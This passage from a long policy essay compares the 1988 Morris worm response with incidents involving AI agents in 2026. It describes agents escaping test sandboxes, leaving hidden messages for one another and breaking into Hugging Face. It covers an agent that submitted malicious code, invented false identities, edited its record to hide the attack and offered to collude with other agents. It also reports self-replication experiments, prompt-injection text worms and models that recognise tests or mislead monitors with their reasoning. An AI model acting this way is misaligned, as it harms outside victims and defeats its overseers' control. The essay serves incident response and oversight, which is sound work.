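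Pethia compared the center to a fire department, whose fire engines get the attention while its prevention work does more good in the long run. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a fire department can usually count on an enforced building code, and the center had no equivalent for software. By 2003 it was dealing with more than 600 hardware and software makers and pressing them to ship their products with safer settings. It would be unreasonable to blame a small advisory office for the state of the whole industry, but it was a mistake to expect better emergency response to make up for weak software.

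### Sponsor, money and role in 2025 and 2026

DARPA's support lasted longer than the three to five years the staff had expected in 1989. The agency was still guiding the center's plans in 1996. In 2003 the center and the new Department of Homeland Security set up a national team called US-CERT, which took over issuing public alerts. Spafford doubted that another response center was the best approach. US-CERT later became part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), while CERT/CC concentrated on software flaws.

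As of 2026, CERT/CC names CISA as its sponsor on its website. In 2023 CERT/CC said its disclosure work was partly funded by CISA through the Software Engineering Institute's contract with the Defense Department.

The department renewed that contract in 2025 for five years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence (AI)* puts its value at $1.5 billion, an average of $300 million a year. The total is probably a ceiling, since Higher Ed Dive reports that the whole institute took in $148.8 million in grants and contracts in fiscal 2024.

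Despite the renewal, the university cut 75 jobs at the institute, CERT/CC's host, on 8 October 2025. This was a tenth of the institute's workforce, and the university blamed changes in federal funding. A spokeswoman told Stepler (2025) that the cuts covered a variety of roles but did not say how they would affect the institute's work. CISA, CERT/CC's sponsor, was shrinking too. About 774 of its employees had taken buyouts earlier in the year, and Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reported more layoffs the week after the university's cuts.

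A year later the center was still working, mostly out of public view. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* contains more than 3,500 entries, most of which come from private coordination with the companies concerned. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, but they must agree that CERT/CC has the final say on coordination and on what its own site publishes.

A recent case resembles the procedure that Pethia described in 1996. The researcher Tomas Illuminati found that Apple's file system can treat two spellings of a name, such as one with "ß" and one with "ss", as the same file. Some programs compare the names byte by byte and treat them as different, so an attacker can get around a rule that protects a file. The flaw affected many products at once, as the flaws in sendmail and fingerd had.

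CERT/CC published the note *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) on 16 November 2026, 180 days after it notified Apple on 20 May. It had notified the Apache Software Foundation a week after Apple, and other software makers in June. The 180 days were four times CERT/CC's usual deadline, which it can extend by negotiation. Several projects had issued fixes by the time the note was published. Apache's developers rejected the report about one of their products and argued that any fault would lie in programs that used it, but they offered to help with a safer feature. CERT/CC included their answer in the note.

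## What is different when the code is an AI agent

The volunteers of 1988 were skilled, but they were also lucky in the kind of attack they faced. The worm was a fixed program that anyone could capture whole and outside experts could read. It relied on a few flaws that people could fix, and it destroyed no data. It was also easy to notice, and most sites had hours to act.

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out many steps on computers without a person approving each one. Experiments and incidents from 2026 give some idea of which of the six conditions would still hold if responders faced an agent instead of a worm.

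### What responders could capture

An AI agent works in a loop. Ordinary software sends the model instructions and a record of the work so far. The model returns text that includes a command. The software runs the command, adds the result to the record, and starts the loop again. This process involves five parts, which different companies may control.

| Part | What responders could learn from it | How they could switch it off |
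|---|---|---|
| Model | Little directly, since it is a file of billions of numbers | Its company can stop serving it, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy |
| Surrounding software | How the agent runs commands and keeps records | Stop it on each machine |
| Instructions and notes | What somebody asked for and what the agent has tried | Delete or change them on each machine |
| Accounts and keys | Where the agent has been, if the services keep logs | Each service can revoke its own |
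| Computing power | Whatever is still in memory and on disk | The machine's owner or the server company can cut it off |

Copies of an agent's model would be as uniform as copies of the worm were. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model normally cannot read its own weights, the numbers that make it up, but that an agent with access to the file containing them could copy the file perfectly. A responder who seized one copy would have the same model that was running everywhere else.

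Reading an agent's code would be less useful than reading the worm's was in 1988. The worm's binary contained the code for everything the worm could do, and a few people could read all of it in a week. An agent's next step depends on its weights, its instructions, what it has just found, and partly on chance. Researchers can interpret weights only in part, so nobody could rule out a time bomb by reading them.

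### Tests of self-replication

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, Palisade Research, 2026) tested whether an agent could do what the worm did. The researchers gave the agent a single prompt, instructing it to break into another machine and install a working copy of a model there, along with the surrounding software. The other machine ran a web application with one deliberate flaw, which the agent had to find itself. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

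| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Not given | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |

The two Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The Claude and GPT models run only on their companies' systems and could not reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure skill at breaking in and setting up a model, not whether a company's model could escape with its own weights.

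In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It exploited a different flaw at each of the three hops, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a hop.

Repair in 1988 depended most on the worm having only a few ways in. But an agent that looks for whatever flaw a machine has can carry on after any particular patch. The patch is still worth installing, though it blocks only one way in.

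Responders may have at least as much time to act as they did in 1988. If every AI agent copied itself successfully every 54 minutes, there would be more than 1,000 copies after ten rounds, or about nine hours. DARPA's staff and Cliff Stoll estimated that the 1988 worm took between 7 and 11 hours to reach its first thousand machines. Nine hours is the shortest time the agent would need, because most attempts in the tests failed. The number of copies grows only if each one produces more than one other on average, which takes more than three attempts at a success rate of 33 percent. In tests of the larger Qwen model, the rate fell to 6 percent by the third hop, so a copy would need about 16 attempts.

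Real networks would be harder in other ways. The test machines had no defenses apart from the application's login, and the researchers told the agent where to find them. A target also needed graphics processors (GPUs), the expensive chips that run large models, and few servers on the Internet have suitable ones. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle. I expect that obstacle to last longer than any lack of skill, since Anthropic's models went from 6 to 81 percent in nine months.

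Moving a copied model and starting it up also produces heavy network traffic and unusual GPU activity that defenders could notice. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly two million times the size of the worm's main program. But AI companies move files like this every day, and the agents did not all transfer them in the same way. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for an organization to detect an intrusion, far longer than any of these attacks would take.

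Air and colleagues report that models' scores on replication tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but that the institute saw no model try to replicate unprompted.

### Worms made of text

Some researchers have built worms that consist of text and carry no AI model. An attacker puts the text where somebody's AI agent will read it, such as in an email, with instructions for the agent to pass it on. The Morris II study of 2024 did this with AI email assistants under simulated conditions.

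Later experiments moved to software that people actually use. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a prompt that spread among agents running on OpenClaw. That system has more than 40,000 active installations, and each agent keeps its standing instructions in text files. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes text that passes between different makes of agent software without human action, through files that the agents save and later reread.

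These are viruses by Spafford's definitions, because they do nothing until another program runs them. They are the closest modern equivalent to what Berkeley and MIT faced. Their text is short, an infected machine holds a complete copy, and anybody can read it without a disassembler. The machines they reach don't need GPUs, because each victim's agent carries out the instructions.

An AI agent is harder to repair than fingerd, which was missing one length check. A model that takes instructions from an email has a general weakness with no equivalent patch. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* adds that reading a file can be more dangerous for an agent than writing one. A site that protects its own files from tampering could still have its agents infected by files they read from elsewhere. Responders would have to clean the instruction files and restrict what agents may do after reading outside material.

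### Weeks of warning signs at OpenAI

Noisy activity helps defenders only if somebody understands what it means. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had given the agents cybersecurity problems to solve in an environment meant to isolate them from the Internet. The agents got out through flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers.

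OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Late on 4 July the agents made the package server unavailable, much as the worm had done to Utah's VAX. The next day staff discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of the server, and took it offline. Staff made several repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the Internet a day later and got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

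The people leading the response in early July did not realize that the agents were using the server to leave one another messages. They had a plausible explanation for the overloaded machine and a way to repair it. Gene Spafford had made much the same mistake at Purdue, but he realized it within the hour. OpenAI did not link its agents to Hugging Face until 20 July, after it had received another alert and compared stolen credentials with Hugging Face.

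### The attack on a software project

Around the same time, AISI had an incident of its own. In 122 runs, it had asked seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as retrieving protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given them Internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

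In the most serious attempt, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

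The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI noticed it on the last morning because data was leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They could do this because the agents were all on AISI's own systems.

AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. Some tasks had faulty instructions that made them look impossible to solve as intended, although agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound. Even so, the incident suggests that reading an agent's instructions offers less reassurance than decompiling the worm did in 1988. Mythos 5's instructions would have been just as reassuring to read, since its only assigned task was to solve an exercise, but the agent came up with the attack on the maintainer while working on it.

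### Running the agent again

AISI's researchers later reran Mythos 5 under controlled conditions, much as MIT's team had run the worm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the record of the attack up to the point where the model was about to submit its code. They edited the model's summary of its work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue with simulated tools.

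With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section forbidding the attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples. But when they asked it directly about the same situation, it usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Questioning a captured agent is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do.

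Running the agent once is not much better. If it attacks in 3 of 25 runs, someone who repeats that last test five times has about an even chance of seeing no attack. The worm also made random choices, but the MIT team could read the routine that made them and see every possible outcome.

The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The other six did so in 8 percent or fewer, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried. The low scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic's newer models noted much more often that their conduct might be being tested. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89 percent of samples. The 1988 worm could not recognize a test network, so MIT could assume that the worm was behaving normally.

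In one respect, an AI agent's actions can be easier to understand than the worm's were in 1988, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. Järviniemi and colleagues consider that record essential to understanding the incident. But the reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and a monitor that accepted them could have let the attack pass.

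### A hypothetical agent on a company's model

A hypothetical case makes the rest of the comparison easier to follow. A small firm sets an agent to collect prices from websites. The agent then does several things nobody at the firm asked for. To finish sooner, it opens accounts with three server companies and copies itself to 40 rented machines. Some of the copies use passwords they found online to get into restricted parts of the websites.

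Suppose a company owns the model and serves it over the Internet. Each rented machine then holds only the surrounding software, the instructions and a set of keys. The copy of the agent on that machine sends a request to the company for every step.

Staff at one of the websites would probably be the first to notice the attack. They would see strange logins from rented servers but would not know which model was behind them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that three days after the break-in, the company could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. The company running the model would have a better view, since it would see similar requests coming from 40 places under one customer's keys.

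But someone has to review the transcripts to find such incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents in which its models had got into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which that search missed and staff found only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The company found nothing else as serious. This larger search came seven months after the earliest incident.

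A hosted model makes isolation much easier for responders. Once the company revokes the keys, all 40 copies can no longer choose a next step, wherever they are. Nobody in 1988 could stop every copy of the worm at once. Programs the copies had already started would keep running, so the server companies would still have to preserve the machines as evidence and shut them down.

The switch also works only on keys and models that the company knows about. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 stores that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July the company had shut down all known work involving the main model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version running on its own computers.

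Analysts with the company's logs could read the instructions, commands and results in order, which is far more than Stan Zanarotti and Ted Ts'o got from a core dump. Outsiders would have to ask the company for those logs or rely on their own records. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze, and the safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

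Diana Kelley, security chief of Noma Security, complained in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered verified responders a way around this. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program for cyber defense, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A site that had not arranged such access before an attack would lose time during it, as people did in 1988 when they had no telephone number for Berkeley.

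Responders would repair the websites in familiar ways, by changing the passwords, closing the security holes and rebuilding the machines. They would also have to remove everything the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator control. The worm also reinfected cleaned machines, but only from copies that were still running.

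The company could repair its side for all customers at once, without shipping tapes. OpenAI found that running its models with the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

### The same agent on an open-weight model

Now suppose the firm's agent runs on a downloaded model, and each of the 40 machines has its own copy of the weights. No company receives its requests, so there is no central log and no keys to revoke.

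The server companies would have the best chance of detecting it, because they would see large transfers and busy GPUs. But each company would see only its own share, and busy GPUs are normal because customers rent them to keep them busy. The firm's bill might be a better warning sign. Air and colleagues put the price of a machine that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so 40 of them would cost the firm between $960 and $1,920 a day.

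To isolate the agent, responders would have to find every machine. If they shut down 39 and missed one, and that copy and its successors each made another every 54 minutes, there would be more than 40 again within five and a half hours. This again assumes that every attempt works, and also that the agent can still rent machines. The second assumption suggests that the firm's bank and the three server companies should stop the payments and freeze the accounts before anyone hunts for individual copies. If the agent had broken into the machines instead of renting them, responders would have to reach 40 separate owners, and the situation would be much closer to the one in 1988.

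Disconnecting a machine from the network would stop the copy of the agent running on it from spreading or attacking anyone. The model would keep running because it needs nothing from outside the machine, and responders could study it there.

Outsiders could analyze this agent more easily than the hosted one. They could seize the weights, the software and the instructions together, and if the model was published, any number of volunteers could run it without a company's permission. But they would not have a complete history, because each machine would hold only the record of its own copy, if that record survived. Somebody would have to combine 40 of them.

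The websites would need the same repairs in both versions. Responders could not repair the model, because a corrected release would not change copies already in use. They also could not rely on the model to refuse. In Palisade's tests, the larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 first-hop runs, but Air and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can remove safety training by training the model further. Even if the agent in this example disappeared completely, someone else could start again from the same weights.

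### How far the comparison holds

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues for treating an agent like any other intruder. It argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new at Hugging Face, but its techniques were old. The remedies it recommends are old too: isolating whatever runs outside code, limiting what each account can do and replacing credentials often. OpenAI reached a similar view of the fundamentals, but adds that no single control should count as reliable. The details of the attacks support both. Exposed credentials gave the agents access in roughly the way reused passwords and trusted logins had for the worm, and a careful person stopped the attack on the open-source project.

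Other writers stress problems that the old remedies don't address. Air and colleagues argue that once an agent starts to replicate outside the systems it began on, there is "no single off switch". This is right for open-weight models but too strong for hosted ones, because the hosting company has something close to an off switch. OpenAI emphasizes that agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor separately, whereas the worm's copies exchanged only the signals that determined which of them would quit.

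The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* questions whether tests before release can be the main safeguard, because the most worrying behavior of one Anthropic model emerged only later, in monitored use inside the company. It recommends putting more effort into monitoring systems as they run and handling incidents. The replays at AISI support this view. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, responders will learn some of what they need only during the emergency.

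I think the comparison with 1988 is most reliable for repair and communication, because responders still have to close holes, replace passwords and reach the right person quickly. It is least reliable for analysis, because nobody can be sure from studying an agent what it will do next.

Comparing AI agents to the worm can also make people watch for the wrong thing. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has reported that a model copied its own weights to a new machine in the July incidents. The agents used stolen credentials, false identities and messages left for other agents, which makes them more like the human intruder behind the first call to CERT/CC than like Morris's worm. Monitoring only for self-copying code would have missed the July incidents.

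## Who would coordinate a response to an AI agent today

As of early December 2026, nobody in the United States had clear responsibility for coordinating the response to an AI agent that had escaped its operator's control. More than 400 people discussed AI incidents at a federal workshop in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists, as work still to do, clarifying who is responsible for what among the companies that develop models, those that deploy them and their users. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.)

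Several organizations could do part of the job. The table measures them against five things people asked for at the review meeting of 8 November 1988.

| Function | Nearest equivalent for AI incidents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A known contact point | CERT/CC for flaws, CISA and the FBI for break-ins, and a planned federal system for AI companies | A victim may not know which company's model is attacking |
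| Experts on call | CERT/CC's AI team and the AI companies' own staff | Outsiders need the companies' permission to see their logs |
| A channel that survives the incident | Ordinary telephones, and a US-China line that the two governments have agreed to set up | An agent may be able to read the responders' messages |
| Authenticated fixes | Digitally signed software updates | A signature cannot repair a model that people have already downloaded |
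| One public voice | None | Companies, victims and agencies make separate announcements |

### Whom to call

A company that finds an AI agent in its systems would normally report it like any other break-in. Somebody who finds a flaw in an AI product can use FLARE-AI, a reporting system that forwards reports to the platform where CERT/CC coordinates with manufacturers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, specialists at CERT/CC and its AI team review each report and, if it warrants disclosure, arrange that with the affected developers and vendors. This suits a flaw shared by several companies' products, as the sendmail flaw was. It is less useful to somebody whose servers an agent is attacking at 3 a.m., because that person needs to reach whoever can stop the agent.

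AI companies are getting a separate channel for reporting problems to the government. In October 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system for companies to give early warning of break-ins, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

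Victims also need a way to warn AI companies. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the main federal guidance on the subject, advises developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But three days after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company still didn't know whose model had attacked it. A victim in that position would have to contact every large AI company and hope that one of them recognized its own agent. A single office that could ask all the companies to search their logs would be much more useful than separate reporting channels at each company.

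In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit, because the agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organizations that train or test agents, and "Coordinate with Affected Parties" is only the eighth of its ten practices.

### Experts inside and outside the companies

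CERT/CC's host, the Software Engineering Institute, also has an AI Security Incident Response Team. Researchers there decided in the summer of 2023 that AI needed its own team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. They asked it to develop methods of responding to incidents in AI and machine-learning systems and to coordinate the people who respond. Carnegie Mellon University presented the team as an extension of the institute's experience, since 1988, in analyzing flaws and coordinating repairs.

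This is a sensible place for the work because the team can use CERT/CC's contacts with manufacturers and its disclosure procedures. The team also shares CERT/CC's main weakness, since it can advise an AI company but cannot order the company to revoke an agent's keys or hand over a transcript.

CISA has tried to arrange help in advance too. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative brings together federal agencies, companies and foreign partners. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises in which participants worked through simulated AI security incidents. CISA used the results in a playbook released on 14 January 2025. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that AI providers, developers and adopters can use the playbook to share information with the agency and its partners,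 though sharing is voluntary.

The exercises may be more valuable than the playbook because participants at least meet the people they may have to call. In 1988, volunteers could call people they knew at Berkeley in the middle of the night. But CISA has lost many employees since it published the playbook, and contacts made in an exercise are only useful while those people still work there.

The people best placed to stop a hosted agent work for the company that runs its model. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to organize this work better in an accord they signed with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

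The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies have now accepted:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

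An internal team could act during an incident if it had the power to stop a model, but a team that only monitors might not help. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody stopped the test. An auditor will mostly find such failures afterward, and the companies have set no date for finishing the audits.

The accord also leaves out many models. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests, has not signed it. Neither have the thousands of firms that run agents on other companies' models.

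### Channels, fixes and announcements

The people at the 1988 meeting wanted telephone lines in case the network failed. Anyone responding to an AI agent also has to worry about eavesdropping. The agents at OpenAI created administrator accounts, and an agent with that kind of access to a company's email or chat could read the plan for shutting it down or send false instructions in a manager's name. An emergency channel therefore has to run on accounts and machines that the agent has never been able to reach. A printed list of telephone numbers would meet part of this need cheaply.

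Governments need a way to contact each other when an incident crosses borders. The United States and China announced a channel for this in late September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a broader dialogue on AI would meet by November. The White House's sentence on incidents, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says the countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese sentence is similar but refers to "AI incidents". Neither sentence defines an incident or specifies who would answer a call.

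The line could matter a great deal for open-weight models, since Chinese companies make several of the best ones and an agent can rent computers in either country. It might help American officials find the Chinese official who can get a server switched off. The Conficker group had to find such contacts itself, one country at a time.

China has been preparing for domestic AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the Chinese government classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. An American calling China about an AI agent might therefore reach someone with a written procedure, but a procedure for a company's chatbot may not cover an agent spreading through another country's servers.

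Authenticating a fix is much easier than in 1988. Software makers now attach digital signatures to their updates, so a computer can check who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it. This would have answered Rick Spanbauer's question about the Silicon Graphics patch. But a signature does not show that the fix works, and the owner of a downloaded model can ignore an update. Responders also send one another advice that no software maker signs, such as a list of accounts to disable. A forged list could trick an administrator into locking out the people fighting the agent.

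Nobody speaks to the press on behalf of everyone involved. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Until then, the public had only Hugging Face's account of the attack.

A single spokesman would not have done much better, because at first not even OpenAI knew whose agents they were. Separate announcements also helped because Hugging Face had no reason to play down OpenAI's mistakes. One official source makes most sense for urgent instructions, such as which keys to revoke, but victims and companies should remain free to publish their own accounts.

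### What companies have to report, and when

The federal guidance defines a new kind of event, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The actions must also compromise the rules or security measures that its operator set up to limit the task or keep people in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

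*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that no ordinary definition of a cyberattack would cover. Anthropic told a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. The practice page didn't load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and its systems were never compromised.

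The definition excludes anything that an attacker or the operator told the agent to do. Under it, a worm made of text would be a cybersecurity incident, as would a break-in by an agent whose owner had ordered it to copy itself. The distinction is useful for studying what models do by themselves, but it is a poor way to decide who should handle an incident, because responders will often not know on the first night whether anybody gave the order. Whoever takes reports should therefore accept them whether or not the agent was following instructions.

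The guidance is voluntary. Some companies also have legal duties:

- The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.
- California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The limit is 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
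- New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has a limit of 72 hours.

These laws produced little information in the summer of 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a think-tank brief on AI governance, points out that the public learned of recent incidents from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold in state law, under which a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the break-in. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU law does not require an independent investigation or make companies share what they learn with other developers.

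Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. The task force has warned companies that it will not tolerate "delayed notification", but it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. The task force was reacting to the visa applications, which Anthropic itself had reported to the government. Punishing companies mainly for what they volunteer would likely discourage them from reporting.

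The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline for reporting it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. If a rule had required a report within 24 hours of that discovery, the report would have come by 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended. But OpenAI's staff had learned on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal server, which seems to meet the federal definition of a control incident. Under that definition, the same 24-hour rule would have required a report by 6 July, the day before OpenAI restarted the tests and five days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

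An official who read the report might have asked how OpenAI knew that the agents no longer had access. The answer might not have changed anything, since OpenAI's staff thought they had fixed the problem.

A reporting deadline can't help until somebody notices the incident. In July a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months, but most of it passed before anybody at Anthropic knew. A strict deadline could have shortened the delay by a week or two, and better monitoring could have prevented the rest.

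The table shows which arrangements bind anyone and which could help while an incident is still going on.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Use during an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act reporting | Compulsory, in force | Alerts officials, but the company has to stop the agent |
| California reporting | Compulsory, in force | Same, and only above a high threshold |
| New York reporting | Compulsory from January 2027 | Same |
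| Federal key practices | Voluntary | Considerable, if a company has already built ways to stop its agents |
| CISA playbook | Voluntary | Sharing technical details |
| CERT/CC's AI team | Operating, advisory | Analyzing flaws and contacting manufacturers |
| Companies' safety teams | Voluntary, due by 31 December | Potentially the greatest, if they can halt a model |
| External auditors | Voluntary, due by 31 December | Little |
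| US-China channel | Agreed in September | Reaching officials in the other country |

Most of the mandatory arrangements concern notifying the government, while most of the arrangements that could stop an agent are voluntary. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. A company can do both well and still have no one ready to shut down an agent.

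### Proposals for emergencies

Much AI safety research tries to prevent a loss of control, but fewer people have worked on how to respond to one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic cases into those where people could regain control at extreme cost and those where they could not. In the second kind, the only thing that would help is earlier investment in restricting what an AI could attack. This division is useful for planning budgets but would be less useful in an emergency, because responders could easily spend the first days not knowing which kind of case they faced.

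*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, recommends stronger security for model weights and for the techniques that companies use to build models. It also recommends that developers create a strong safety culture and design systems to be secure from the start. These preventive measures affect what responders can do later. If a thief copies the weights of a hosted model, its company can no longer switch off every copy.

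Other researchers have tried to decide when to raise the alarm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels. At level 1, worrying behavior has appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems that people use. The Hugging Face break-in fits neither level well, because it began in a controlled test and ended on a real company's servers, so officials would have had to argue about which level applied before they could act on it.

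The same difficulty is worse between countries. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments have to escalate early enough for cooperation to help contain the damage, and that their thresholds for doing so have to work in practice. The US-China channel will need an agreed threshold. If the threshold is too high, the call will come after the agent has spread, and if it is too low, each side may suspect the other of using calls to gather information.

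*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) is the most explicit about what a government agency should do during an emergency. Before deploying a powerful system, a developer would write a "national security case", arguing that the system is safe enough in terms of national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would notify the agency within 24 hours, and the agency could coordinate containment. Afterward, the agency could demand information for an investigation and order other developers to improve their security.

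Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, argues that this definition avoids both missed threats and needless alarms. A company would have to report surprises before they did damage, which is better than waiting for an injury. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and a model in testing may not have a case yet if its developer writes one only before deployment.

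GovAI recommends closing this gap by covering training, testing and internal use, along with near-misses. It also says investigators need reliable ways to tell whose agent took an action, and rules on which data a developer must preserve. The preservation rules matter because one company holds most of the evidence about a hosted agent. For example, Anthropic could search its old transcripts for incidents only because it had kept them.

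Companies may not want to keep a detailed record of their own mistakes. Hoefer observes that a candid report helps people prevent the next incident, but can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and frankly. Such protection should cover the act of reporting and perhaps prevent the report from being used against the company in court. If it also covered the harm, a company could escape responsibility for a careless test by reporting it.

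### Authority or persuasion

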